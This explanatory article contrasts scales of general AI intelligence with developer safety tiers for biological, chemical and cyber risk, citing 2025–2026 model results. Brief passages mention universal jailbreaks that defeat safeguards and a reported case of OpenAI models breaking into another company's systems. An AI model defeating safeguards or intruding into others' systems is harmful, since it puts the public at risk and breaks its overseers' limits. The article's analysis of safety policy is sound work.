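# How AI models reach high risk tiers while ranking low on scales of general intelligence

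## Two kinds of scale for AI models

In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the strictest protections it had yet used, as a precaution against people using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. At that time, the best-known scale of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) still put chatbots at its lowest level for AI. METR's *AGI*, an overview of definitions from a research organisation that tests AI models, places ChatGPT and Gemini at that level, as systems that work in a broad range of domains but perform below the median skilled person in most of them. The newest source in the overview dates from 20 May 2025.

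The ratings are compatible because they come from scales with different purposes. A general ladder ranks an AI system by how well it performs across a broad range of cognitive tasks, with AGI at or near the top. A risk tier is a category in a developer's safety policy that requires specified safeguards once a model reaches it or the developer treats the model as having reached it. The chatbot rating dates from September 2023 and was written with ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 in mind. METR repeated it for the systems of 2025 as a class, not for Claude Opus 4 in particular, and it does not apply to the models of 2026.

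### Frontier models and AGI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text (and often images) to answer questions, write code and operate other software. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's protections. Developers train a frontier model and then test it to find out what it can do, because they do not choose its abilities one by one. Both kinds of scale therefore rely heavily on tests.

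AGI has no agreed definition. METR describes the common core as a hypothetical system that would match or exceed human ability across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. People disagree about which humans, which tasks, and whether ability alone is enough. *Position*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, compared nine definitions. The term first appeared in a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term from 2001, meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used an economic test in its 2018 charter, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically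 valuable work". At the permissive end, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that that year's chatbots were already AGIs because they could handle so many topics, tasks and languages.

Morris and colleagues answered that breadth alone does not make a system an AGI. A model that can write code or do mathematics without being reliably correct has the range of a general intelligence but not the performance. They also settled several other disputes by stipulation. Their definition of AGI concerns what a system can do, whatever its mechanism, so consciousness is irrelevant. It requires the ability to learn new skills but not to perform physical tasks, and a system can meet it without being deployed.

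Definitions of AGI differ widely. On Levels of AGI, the scale that Morris and colleagues built, what Agüera y Arcas and Norvig count as AGI sits at the lowest AI level, Legg's version sits one level higher, and OpenAI's sits near the top. A reader therefore learns little from a bare claim that a model "is" or "is not" AGI, which is much of the reason for having a scale. Morris and colleagues modelled theirs on the levels of driving automation, which gave engineers and regulators a common vocabulary for cars that partly drive themselves. They wanted a similar way to compare AI models, follow progress and assess risk without waiting for a single endpoint, and they intended each level to have its own benchmarks and list of risks. Their scale thus ties risk to general performance, whereas developers who write safety policies look for dangerous abilities directly.

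### The parts of a developer safety policy

A developer safety policy is a company's published account of how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The current edition is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary. The other two large developers have their own policies, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. The companies use different terms, but their policies have much the same structure, and OpenAI's handling of biology is an example.

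OpenAI starts by choosing which risks to track. It tracks a risk if it can trace a plausible causal path to severe harm, can measure the ability that would enable that harm, and expects harm that existing tools (such as those of 2021) could not already produce. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement meet these criteria. Nuclear and radiological weapons do not yet, and OpenAI keeps them on a list for further research.

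For each tracked risk, the company writes a threat model that describes who would do the harm, how they would do it, and where an AI model would help them. In OpenAI's lower biological scenario, non-state terrorists use known biological agents, and AI makes such attacks more likely and more frequent. Google starts from the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and identifies the minimum set of abilities a model would need for them. The evidence behind these scenarios is thin. For its Gemini 3 Pro model, Google drew on public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement, and it called the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain because historical data was lacking.

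Developers use the threat model to set a capability threshold, a written description of a dangerous ability that marks the lower edge of a risk tier. Evaluations then estimate where a model stands relative to that threshold. Since nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, developers rely on substitutes, such as laboratory studies in which novices attempt harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (OpenAI, 2025) acknowledges that the company's assessments depend on hard-to-test assumptions about the path to a weapon and cannot definitively predict misuse. Google sets "alert thresholds" to catch a model that may reach a dangerous level before its next full assessment, and it gives the model extra tools and computing power during testing because outsiders may do the same. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped naming its tests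 in advance because its best tests were changing too often, and began to require a reasoned case that a model was far enough from the threshold.

Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold therefore takes more judgment than marking a test. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice. Google says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

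The last part is the required safeguards. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get out of a model, such as by blocking dangerous answers, and security controls protect the weights from theft. OpenAI has two tiers, High and Critical, which it assigns separately for each tracked risk, so a model can be High in biology and below High in cybersecurity. Safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI can release a High model. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, and OpenAI has committed in writing to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would suffice.

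Anthropic has redefined its tiers, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), twice. At first they described both models and protections. Since October 2024 an ASL has meant only a set of protections. ASL-3, which Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4, is meant to stop sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. Since February 2026 Anthropic has used the levels only for protections already in place. It found fixed lists of controls too rigid for more capable future models, so for those it describes the safety argument that a developer should be able to make. The levels still distinguish between its current models. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that February, Claude Opus 4.6 has ASL-3 protections and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 has the lighter ASL-2.

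### Uplift, novices and the biological thresholds

Uplift, one of the two main terms in the biological thresholds, is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they would have had without it. Developers make different assumptions about those tools. OpenAI compares the model with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic aimed its 2025 protections at help beyond what was possible without large language models, but for novel weapons its 2026 policy gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

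Because the baseline is fixed in the past, it excludes current rival chatbots, so a new model can provide uplift even if every rival already gives the same help. Google considers the rivals at a later step, when it judges how much risk a release would add given that they are already available.

A novice, in this context, is a person with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, but no specialist experience. This definition excludes much of the general public but still covers a very large number of people. By contrast, Anthropic estimates that the world-leading specialists a novel weapons project would otherwise need to draw on number in the hundreds. A model that gives novices a substitute for expertise would enlarge the pool of possible attackers far more than one that makes existing experts faster.

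The table paraphrases the thresholds. Anthropic's lower threshold in 2025, CBRN-3, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's main worry at this threshold was that many users would gain access to an unguarded model, more probably through a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests) than through theft of the weights. The threshold about state programmes dates from March 2025, according to the version history in Anthropic (2026). The 2026 thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2 for short, cover only chemical and biological weapons.

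| Policy | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | CBRN-3: help with CBRN weapons, with wide access to an unguarded model as the main threat | Substantial uplift to CBRN development by state programmes with moderate resources |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | CB-1: significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, known weapons capable of catastrophic damage | CB-2: a substitute for scarce experts that would let a well-resourced team design and deploy a novel weapon with catastrophic potential |
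| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Critical: an expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model, connected to equipment, can itself complete the whole production cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat |
| Google, April 2026 | Tracked level: uplift to actors with low to medium resources that creates a material risk of attacks with significant harm, short of severe | Critical level: uplift to the same actors that adds expected harm on a severe scale |

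Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High are similar. Both concern a novice and a known weapon, and the next tier in each policy concerns a novel weapon and people with far more skill or money. OpenAI describes High as amplifying existing pathways to severe harm and Critical as introducing new ones. Google's two levels differ in how much harm would follow, but they involve the same actors, whom Google describes by their resources rather than their training. Google has no separate level for experts who build something new, so its "critical" level in biology is closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical.

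The wording of risk thresholds also changes. In February 2026, Anthropic's scenario for novel weapons involved damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The company revised the threshold in May, and its July text covers weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A statement that a model is above or below a threshold is therefore precise only if it includes a date and a policy version.

The table uses version 3.4 of Anthropic's text, in effect since 8 July 2026, version 3.1 of Google's, from 17 April 2026, and version 2 of OpenAI's, from 15 April 2025. The status of OpenAI's text is less settled. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* on 18 August that OpenAI was preparing a new version after its models broke into another company's systems. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that by November the company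 had added new processes, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

### Breadth and the burden of proof

Scales of general intelligence and risk tiers differ in how many abilities count. To rise on the scale of Morris and colleagues, a system must reach the required performance on most cognitive tasks, so excelling at a few is not enough. A biological risk threshold concerns help with one kind of project, so a model that gives a biology graduate sound laboratory advice can cross it while failing at most of an office worker's daily tasks. Morris and colleagues anticipated this possibility, warning that the order in which systems acquire skills may matter for safety. Their example was a system that becomes strong in chemical engineering before it becomes strong in ethical reasoning.

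The two kinds of scale also differ in what must be proved. A model gets a rating on a general scale only if it has shown the required performance. Risk tiers can work the other way round, with safeguards applying unless the developer can show that the model is below the threshold. Under the 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, the company could keep a model on ASL-2 only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Doubt about an ability can therefore put a model in a higher risk tier, even though the same doubt keeps its general rating low.

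In 2026, OpenAI made both kinds of statement about the cybersecurity abilities of one model, Astra. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. On 1 September, after more tests, it wrote in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model met the Critical threshold.

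## How a model is placed on a general ladder

A general ladder turns results from many tasks into one rating, which depends on both the tests and the rule for combining their results. Levels of AGI, by Morris and colleagues, sets a minimum standard that a system must meet on most tasks. A newer scale adds up points across ten areas of ability.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues rate a system on performance and generality. Performance, or depth, is how well the system does a task compared with people, and it has six levels. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance, and it has two categories. A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

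| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
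| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures) | None yet |

From Level 2 (Competent) upwards, the percentiles compare a system with adults who already have the relevant skill. A model's English writing, for instance, is compared with that of literate, fluent adults. At the Emerging level, the comparison is with an unskilled person. To move from Emerging to Competent, a system therefore has to go from roughly matching someone with no training to matching the median skilled adult.

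Requiring a minimum on most tasks is different from taking an average. Suppose a model ranks at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on 40 tasks out of 100 and at the 30th percentile on the other 60. Its average is about the 58th percentile, but it reaches the median on only 40 tasks, so it is not Competent, and improving on those 40 would not make it Competent.

The chatbots of September 2023 had this kind of profile. Morris and colleagues judged them Competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays and simple code, but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and anything that depended on getting facts right, and so rated them Emerging overall. The chatbots' language models also appear in the narrow column, rated Competent for the few tasks they did well. Because a single label doesn't show these differences, Morris and colleagues recommend that developers list each model's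 mix of levels in its documentation.

One outstanding ability also counts little toward a general rating. AlphaFold is rated Superhuman in the narrow column because it predicts the shape of proteins better than the world's leading scientists do, but it has no general rating.

The scale has no standard test. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks should count, what share a system must pass, and whether some, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. They expected the share to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. They called their own placements approximate because there was no standard set of tasks.

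Showing that a system has not reached a level is easier than showing that it has. A critic only needs to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot, while someone who claims a high rating has to show success across nearly the whole range of tasks. The paper proposes a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, so a system could not secure a rating by mastering a fixed list and would also have to succeed at tasks written after its training.

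A rating reflects a system's best performance, and its performance in use may be lower. Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 as Expert for its best pictures but thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts needed to produce such pictures. A model's rating can therefore depend on how a tester sets it up. The same problem recurred in 2026 with much larger numbers.

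They also leaned towards including dangerous abilities, such as advanced biochemistry, in a future AGI benchmark. They suggested adding items matched to Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which would connect the two kinds of scale.

### A score out of 100

Two years after the first Levels paper, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more precise method. It defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divided general intelligence into ten domains based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, so a score of 100% signifies AGI. The paper scored GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and its successor GPT-5, released in August 2025.

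| Domain (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history and culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that learned routines cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating text, sound and images | 2 | 4 |
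| Long-term memory storage | Learning new information and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 scored zero in four domains. Two years later, GPT-5 scored zero only in long-term memory storage. The tests for that domain cover things most people do without effort, such as recalling a conversation from the day before or remembering a grocery list. GPT-5 could not retain new information from one conversation to the next. It had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. Of the 43 points it lacked, 35 were in five domains: memory storage, speed, working memory, memory retrieval and vision.

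Each domain can contribute at most 10 points, so extra strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. Topics within a domain are capped too. Science is worth 2 points, and the paper's sample biology question is about the final electron acceptor in cellular respiration, a standard textbook fact. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned the full 2 points. A model with a professional virologist's laboratory knowledge would earn no more, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose to measure what well-educated people commonly know and left out specialist know-how. The score therefore gives almost no information about the expertise relevant to a biological risk threshold. The paper treats such dangers as separate from AGI and lists several dangerous kinds of AI that could arrive before or after it, including a "Pandemic AI" able to engineer new pathogens.

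Developers can partly hide a model's weakness in one ability by using its strength in another, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". In their main example, a model that cannot learn permanently appears to remember because it rereads a very long record of its work each time it answers. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. Developers can also let the model search documents, which reduces its factual errors but does not give it a memory of its own.

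The total has limits that Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. They compare intelligence to an engine held back by its weakest part, but adding up points lets strong areas make up for weak ones. A model could score 90% with no long-term memory at all, which they describe as a form of amnesia, so they advise publishing the full profile alongside the total. The total also depends on the choice to weight all areas equally. If memory storage counted double, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to about 52%. People also grade many of the tasks by hand, so different graders can reach different totals. The 57% is best read as a summary of an uneven profile, and it does not mean that developers had completed 57% of the work towards AGI.

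### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI has its own ladder, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024. Its levels are chatbots, reasoners (which solve problems as well as an educated person), agents (which act on a user's behalf), innovators (which help to invent things) and organisations (which do the work of an organisation). The company told its staff it was on the first level and close to the second. The levels, as reported, came with no tests or pass marks, so a placement is hard for outsiders to check. They also mix ability with autonomy, whereas Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale because a capable system need not work alone.

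Placement on OpenAI's ladder, as on the other two, is based only on what a system has shown, so the company stayed on its first level even while it believed the second was near. On Levels of AGI, enough weak areas block promotion altogether, whereas on the 100-point scale each weak area lowers the model's score by at most the 10 points that area is worth.

### Ratings of models in high risk tiers

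Few models in high risk tiers have their own rating on these ladders. The latest version of the paper by Morris and colleagues, dated 24 September 2025, renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but kept the model placements from September 2023. It rates no models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4.

GPT-5 is the clearest case from 2025. OpenAI began treating its reasoning version as High in biology in August, and in October Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 at 57% on their AGI scale. They wrote that a substantial gap remained before AGI and thought a score of 100% unlikely within a year.

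The best dated record of individual models for 2026 comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the nonprofit ARC Prize. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. A model must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a route to that goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that about 500 members of the public tried the games first, and that people can solve all of them. ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level of a game at the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. A model that reaches the goal only after long trial and error therefore compares poorly with people.

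ARC-AGI-3 is narrower than a general ladder. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, but the games test only part of that ability. Hendrycks and colleagues classified ARC Prize's earlier puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, one of their ten domains. A low score is good evidence that a model lacks something most people have, but a high score doesn't show whether it has the other abilities.

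In the spring of 2026 the scores were close to zero. ARC Prize gave Claude Opus 4.6, which had ASL-3 protections, 0.50% in the April revision of its paper on the benchmark. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly, and on 24 July ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% for that model. The same model scored 97.5% on the first generation of ARC puzzles and 90.4% on the second. The games could still tell leading models apart, but the older puzzles had become almost useless for this.

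Part of the rise depends on the harness, the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can carry from one step to the next. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the harness limited the model's score. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model condense older material when the record grew too long. Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level on the official test.

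ARC Prize replied that it used one standard setup, without any provider's special settings, to keep the comparison fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* agreed with OpenAI that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model, but also described ARC-AGI-3 as a test of pure model performance.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize reported results for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model can keep only the notes it chooses to write. With the Provider Adapter, it can also keep its hidden reasoning and use its developer's method of condensing long records. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The difference was greatest at the low reasoning setting, where Astra scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter.

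Both figures can be defended. People who play the games remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and a model that loses its own is at a disadvantage that has little to do with intelligence. Yet ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes, and the adapter resembles the memory workarounds that Hendrycks and colleagues warned about. The Standard figure is the right one for comparing Astra with earlier models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different tests. On the same test, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

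### Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI?

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after saying that the model met its Critical threshold in cybersecurity. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reported the company's claim that Astra marked the start of an "AGI era". At the news conference, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that in a couple of years people would look back and say AGI was created at about this time. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quoted him as adding, "I think it might be about this model."

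Brockman was predicting how people would come to see Astra, not reporting a test result. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about education, noted in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026) that OpenAI had not officially declared that it had built AGI. He compared Brockman's remark to dating the smartphone era from the first smartphone, which lacked many later features. He called Astra "proto-AGI" and found no public proof that it was better than people at most economically valuable work, which is the standard in OpenAI's charter. The remark was therefore looser than the company's formal definition.

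The best evidence for Brockman's side comes from ARC Prize. With the Provider Adapter and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could solve the games, but it conceded that Astra had passed the human level on this measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested and "a meaningful step change".

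Even so, ARC Prize declined to call Astra an AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW. When it launched the games, ARC Prize had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. In these small, closed games, the same action always has the same effect and each level has a fixed goal, unlike in most problems outside a game. ARC Prize now wants to test open-ended invention and AI systems' ability to improve themselves, neither of which ARC-AGI-3 covers.

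It is also unclear how far success at the games carries over to other problems. Guanghan Ning keeps a private set of interactive puzzles called Witness. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 gained much less over its predecessor on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older Opus 4.8 when a puzzle combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar games, though his test could not show what data Anthropic had used. Kamradt answered that the results did not rule out broader gains in reasoning. The evidence concerns Opus 5 and may not apply to Astra, but the same question arises for any model that improves suddenly on one type of puzzle.

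The Spanish newspaper Expansión reported on 7 September that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, also disputed that Astra is an AGI. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*. His earlier definition, which Morris and colleagues discuss, requires intelligence as resourceful and reliable as a human's. In 2022 he proposed five tasks to test for it: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and turning written mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Morris and colleagues approved of attaching tests to a definition but doubted that passing these five would be enough. The cooking task would also require a robot, while their scale doesn't require one.

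The participants are partly arguing about different things. Brockman was describing a turning point, ARC Prize was judging whether there is enough evidence, and Marcus's definition requires reliability across very different activities. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser observed that the meaning of "AGI", a term once confined to technical papers, had shifted. Better measurements of Astra would help only if the participants first agreed on what to measure.

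### Models since Astra

By late November 2026, Astra's near-perfect result was no longer unusual. ARC Prize's *Results* listed 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October. In November it added 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. The list does not give the harness used for each score, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, so these figures should not be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

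A model's release date does not determine its rank, since some new models on the same list are still near the bottom. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October. Meta's Muse Spark Open, from the same month, scored 0.42%, although it scored 89% on the first generation of ARC puzzles.

Other results from November rank the leading models against one another without showing how close any of them is to AGI. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, but no score on that index stands for AGI. For GPT-6.2, which came out on 17 November, OpenAI emphasised performance at professional work. In a test that bears on reliability, GPT-6.2 Astra had to find and use figures from real spreadsheets and reports. It answered 62.5% of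 the questions correctly on all five attempts, as International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported, so it failed at least once on more than a third of them. The report gives no figure for human analysts, so this does not show that people would be more consistent.

"Far from AGI" is a fair description of the models in high risk tiers up to the spring of 2026. The evidence for Claude Opus 4 is indirect, because METR rated the chatbots of 2025 as a class. The evidence for GPT-5 is a profile with no long-term memory and several other large gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 could solve almost none of the games that ordinary people had solved. The description still fits GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 from that summer, but less securely, because Sol's score depended heavily on the harness and Opus 5 had already scored 30%.

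The description is in dispute from GPT-6 Astra onwards, including for Claude Fable 5.2, the two Gemini 4 models and GPT-6.2, because they too have nearly perfect scores on the games. ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra an AGI is not evidence that Astra is far from being one. Neither research paper rates any of these models, so they have no published scores on the papers' scales for memory, vision or reliability across ordinary tasks.

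"Far" also describes a gap in what a model has shown, which is a poor guide to how soon a later model will close it. Between the spring and September of 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 without the Provider Adapter rose from 0.50% to 62.7%.

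## How one dangerous ability is enough for a risk tier

A model moves up a scale of general intelligence by reaching the required standard in enough areas, while its risk tier depends on far fewer abilities. OpenAI tracks abilities related to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A High rating for any one of these is enough to require safeguards, however poorly the model performs at everything else.

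### Separate ratings, with no average

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for two models the company released in November, assesses each of the three risks separately. For biology, it has one group of tests for High and another for Critical. Because the ratings are separate, a weak result in cybersecurity cannot offset a strong one in biology, as it could if OpenAI averaged them.

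A model's rating for each risk determines which safeguards it needs against that risk. A filter that blocks dangerous biology answers doesn't block malicious code, so a model rated High in both areas needs both kinds of protection. OpenAI applied both to GPT-5.5 Instant, according to the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

Other protections cover the whole model. A thief who copies the weights gets every ability, and a developer cannot pause training for the dangerous abilities alone. The strength of these protections must match the model's highest risk rating, because measures that meet the strictest requirement also meet the weaker ones. If a model's ratings for the three risks are r₁, r₂ and r₃, the whole model needs protection at level max(r₁, r₂, r₃).

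If a developer starts to track a fourth risk, a model's highest risk rating can rise or stay the same, but it cannot fall. Adding new tasks to a general test, however, can lower a model's rating, because the test measures breadth.

When a model is rated Critical for one risk, its exact rating for another can also become less urgent. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI in the newsletter thezvi, doubted that the GPT-6.2 models deserved Critical in biology, though he was not confident. He added that he would have worried more about the question if the models were not already Critical in cybersecurity. His reasoning is sound for theft of the weights, since the cybersecurity rating already calls for the strongest security. It is weaker for the rules on who may use the model for what. OpenAI grants trusted users access only for an approved field, so strict rules for security researchers do not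 determine what a biologist may ask.

### A worked example with ten domains

Compared with skilled adults, a hypothetical model ranks at the 94th percentile in biology and at the 80th, 70th, 55th, 40th, 35th, 25th, 20th, 10th and 5th in nine other domains of equal weight. To count as Competent on Levels of AGI, it would have to reach the 50th percentile in most domains, but it does so in only four. Its mean percentile is 43.4, and its maximum is 94.

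Suppose a lower biological risk tier begins at the 90th percentile and an upper one at the 97th. Real thresholds do not use percentiles, but assuming they do makes the two rules comparable. In the table, "most" means more than half.

| Profile | Domains at the 50th percentile or above | Mean | Biology | Competent? | Risk tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4 | 43.4 | 94 | No | Lower |
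| The 40 and the 35 rise to 50 | 6 | 45.9 | 94 | Yes | Lower |
| Biology rises to 99 | 4 | 43.9 | 99 | No | Upper |
| All domains except biology fall to 5 | 1 | 13.9 | 94 | No | Lower |

Two modest improvements, perhaps in bookkeeping and drafting contracts, raise the model one level on the general intelligence scale without changing its risk tier. A five-point gain in biology moves it into the upper risk tier but doesn't raise its general level, because the gain adds only half a point to the mean and nothing to the count of domains.

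Morris and colleagues expected the required share of tasks to be very high, which would widen the gap. If a model had to reach the median in nine out of ten domains, the invented model would need to improve in five more domains, including the one where it is at the 10th percentile, while its risk tier would still depend only on biology.

The last row is arithmetically correct but unrealistic. A model that read and wrote at the 5th percentile could hardly explain laboratory work, whatever facts it had learned. Useful advice about biology depends on ordinary skills such as understanding a question, following a long document and noticing a contradiction. A simple list of domains wrongly presents these skills as independent.

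### Help with a single step

The example also measures a model's biological ability by ranking it against skilled people. But a risk threshold concerns uplift, which is how much the model helps people do something dangerous, so a model can cross it without being able to complete the dangerous task itself.

In a hypothetical project, five steps must all succeed. A novice has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of four steps and a 10% chance at the fifth. The chance of finishing is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 6.6%. If advice from a model raises the chance at the hard step to 60%, the chance of finishing rises to about 39%. The model cannot do the physical work itself, so it would score zero on a test that only recorded whether it completed the project alone.

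The result depends on which steps the person is likely to fail. If two steps each had a 10% chance of success, the same help with one of them would raise the overall chance from 0.7% to 4.4%. That is again a sixfold increase, but it adds less than 4 percentage points, compared with 33 in the first case. A developer therefore needs to know both how good a model is at each step and which steps stop novices. Trials with human participants are one way to identify those steps.

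OpenAI applies similar reasoning to laboratory science in its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). The card notes that errors compound from one step to the next, so one unreliable step can hold back a whole project. OpenAI hypothesises that a model's abilities would change in kind only once the success rate at each step was fairly high. For a test of whether the model could recognise which of several designed proteins would work, OpenAI set the level of concern at 50% correct answers.

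One dangerous ability is also enough in cybersecurity. OpenAI rates a model High if it removes bottlenecks that currently limit the scale of cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), two of the models it covers, Sol and Terra, could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits (the code that takes advantage of them), but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets without human help. OpenAI treated both models as High.

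High risk in one category is enough to trigger safeguards, but a model may need several skills to reach that level. When OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm by either route, it found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection.

### The ratings of real model families

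OpenAI's releases between May and November 2026 show how separate ratings work in practice. The dates in the table are those of the system cards.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 5 May | High | High | Below High |
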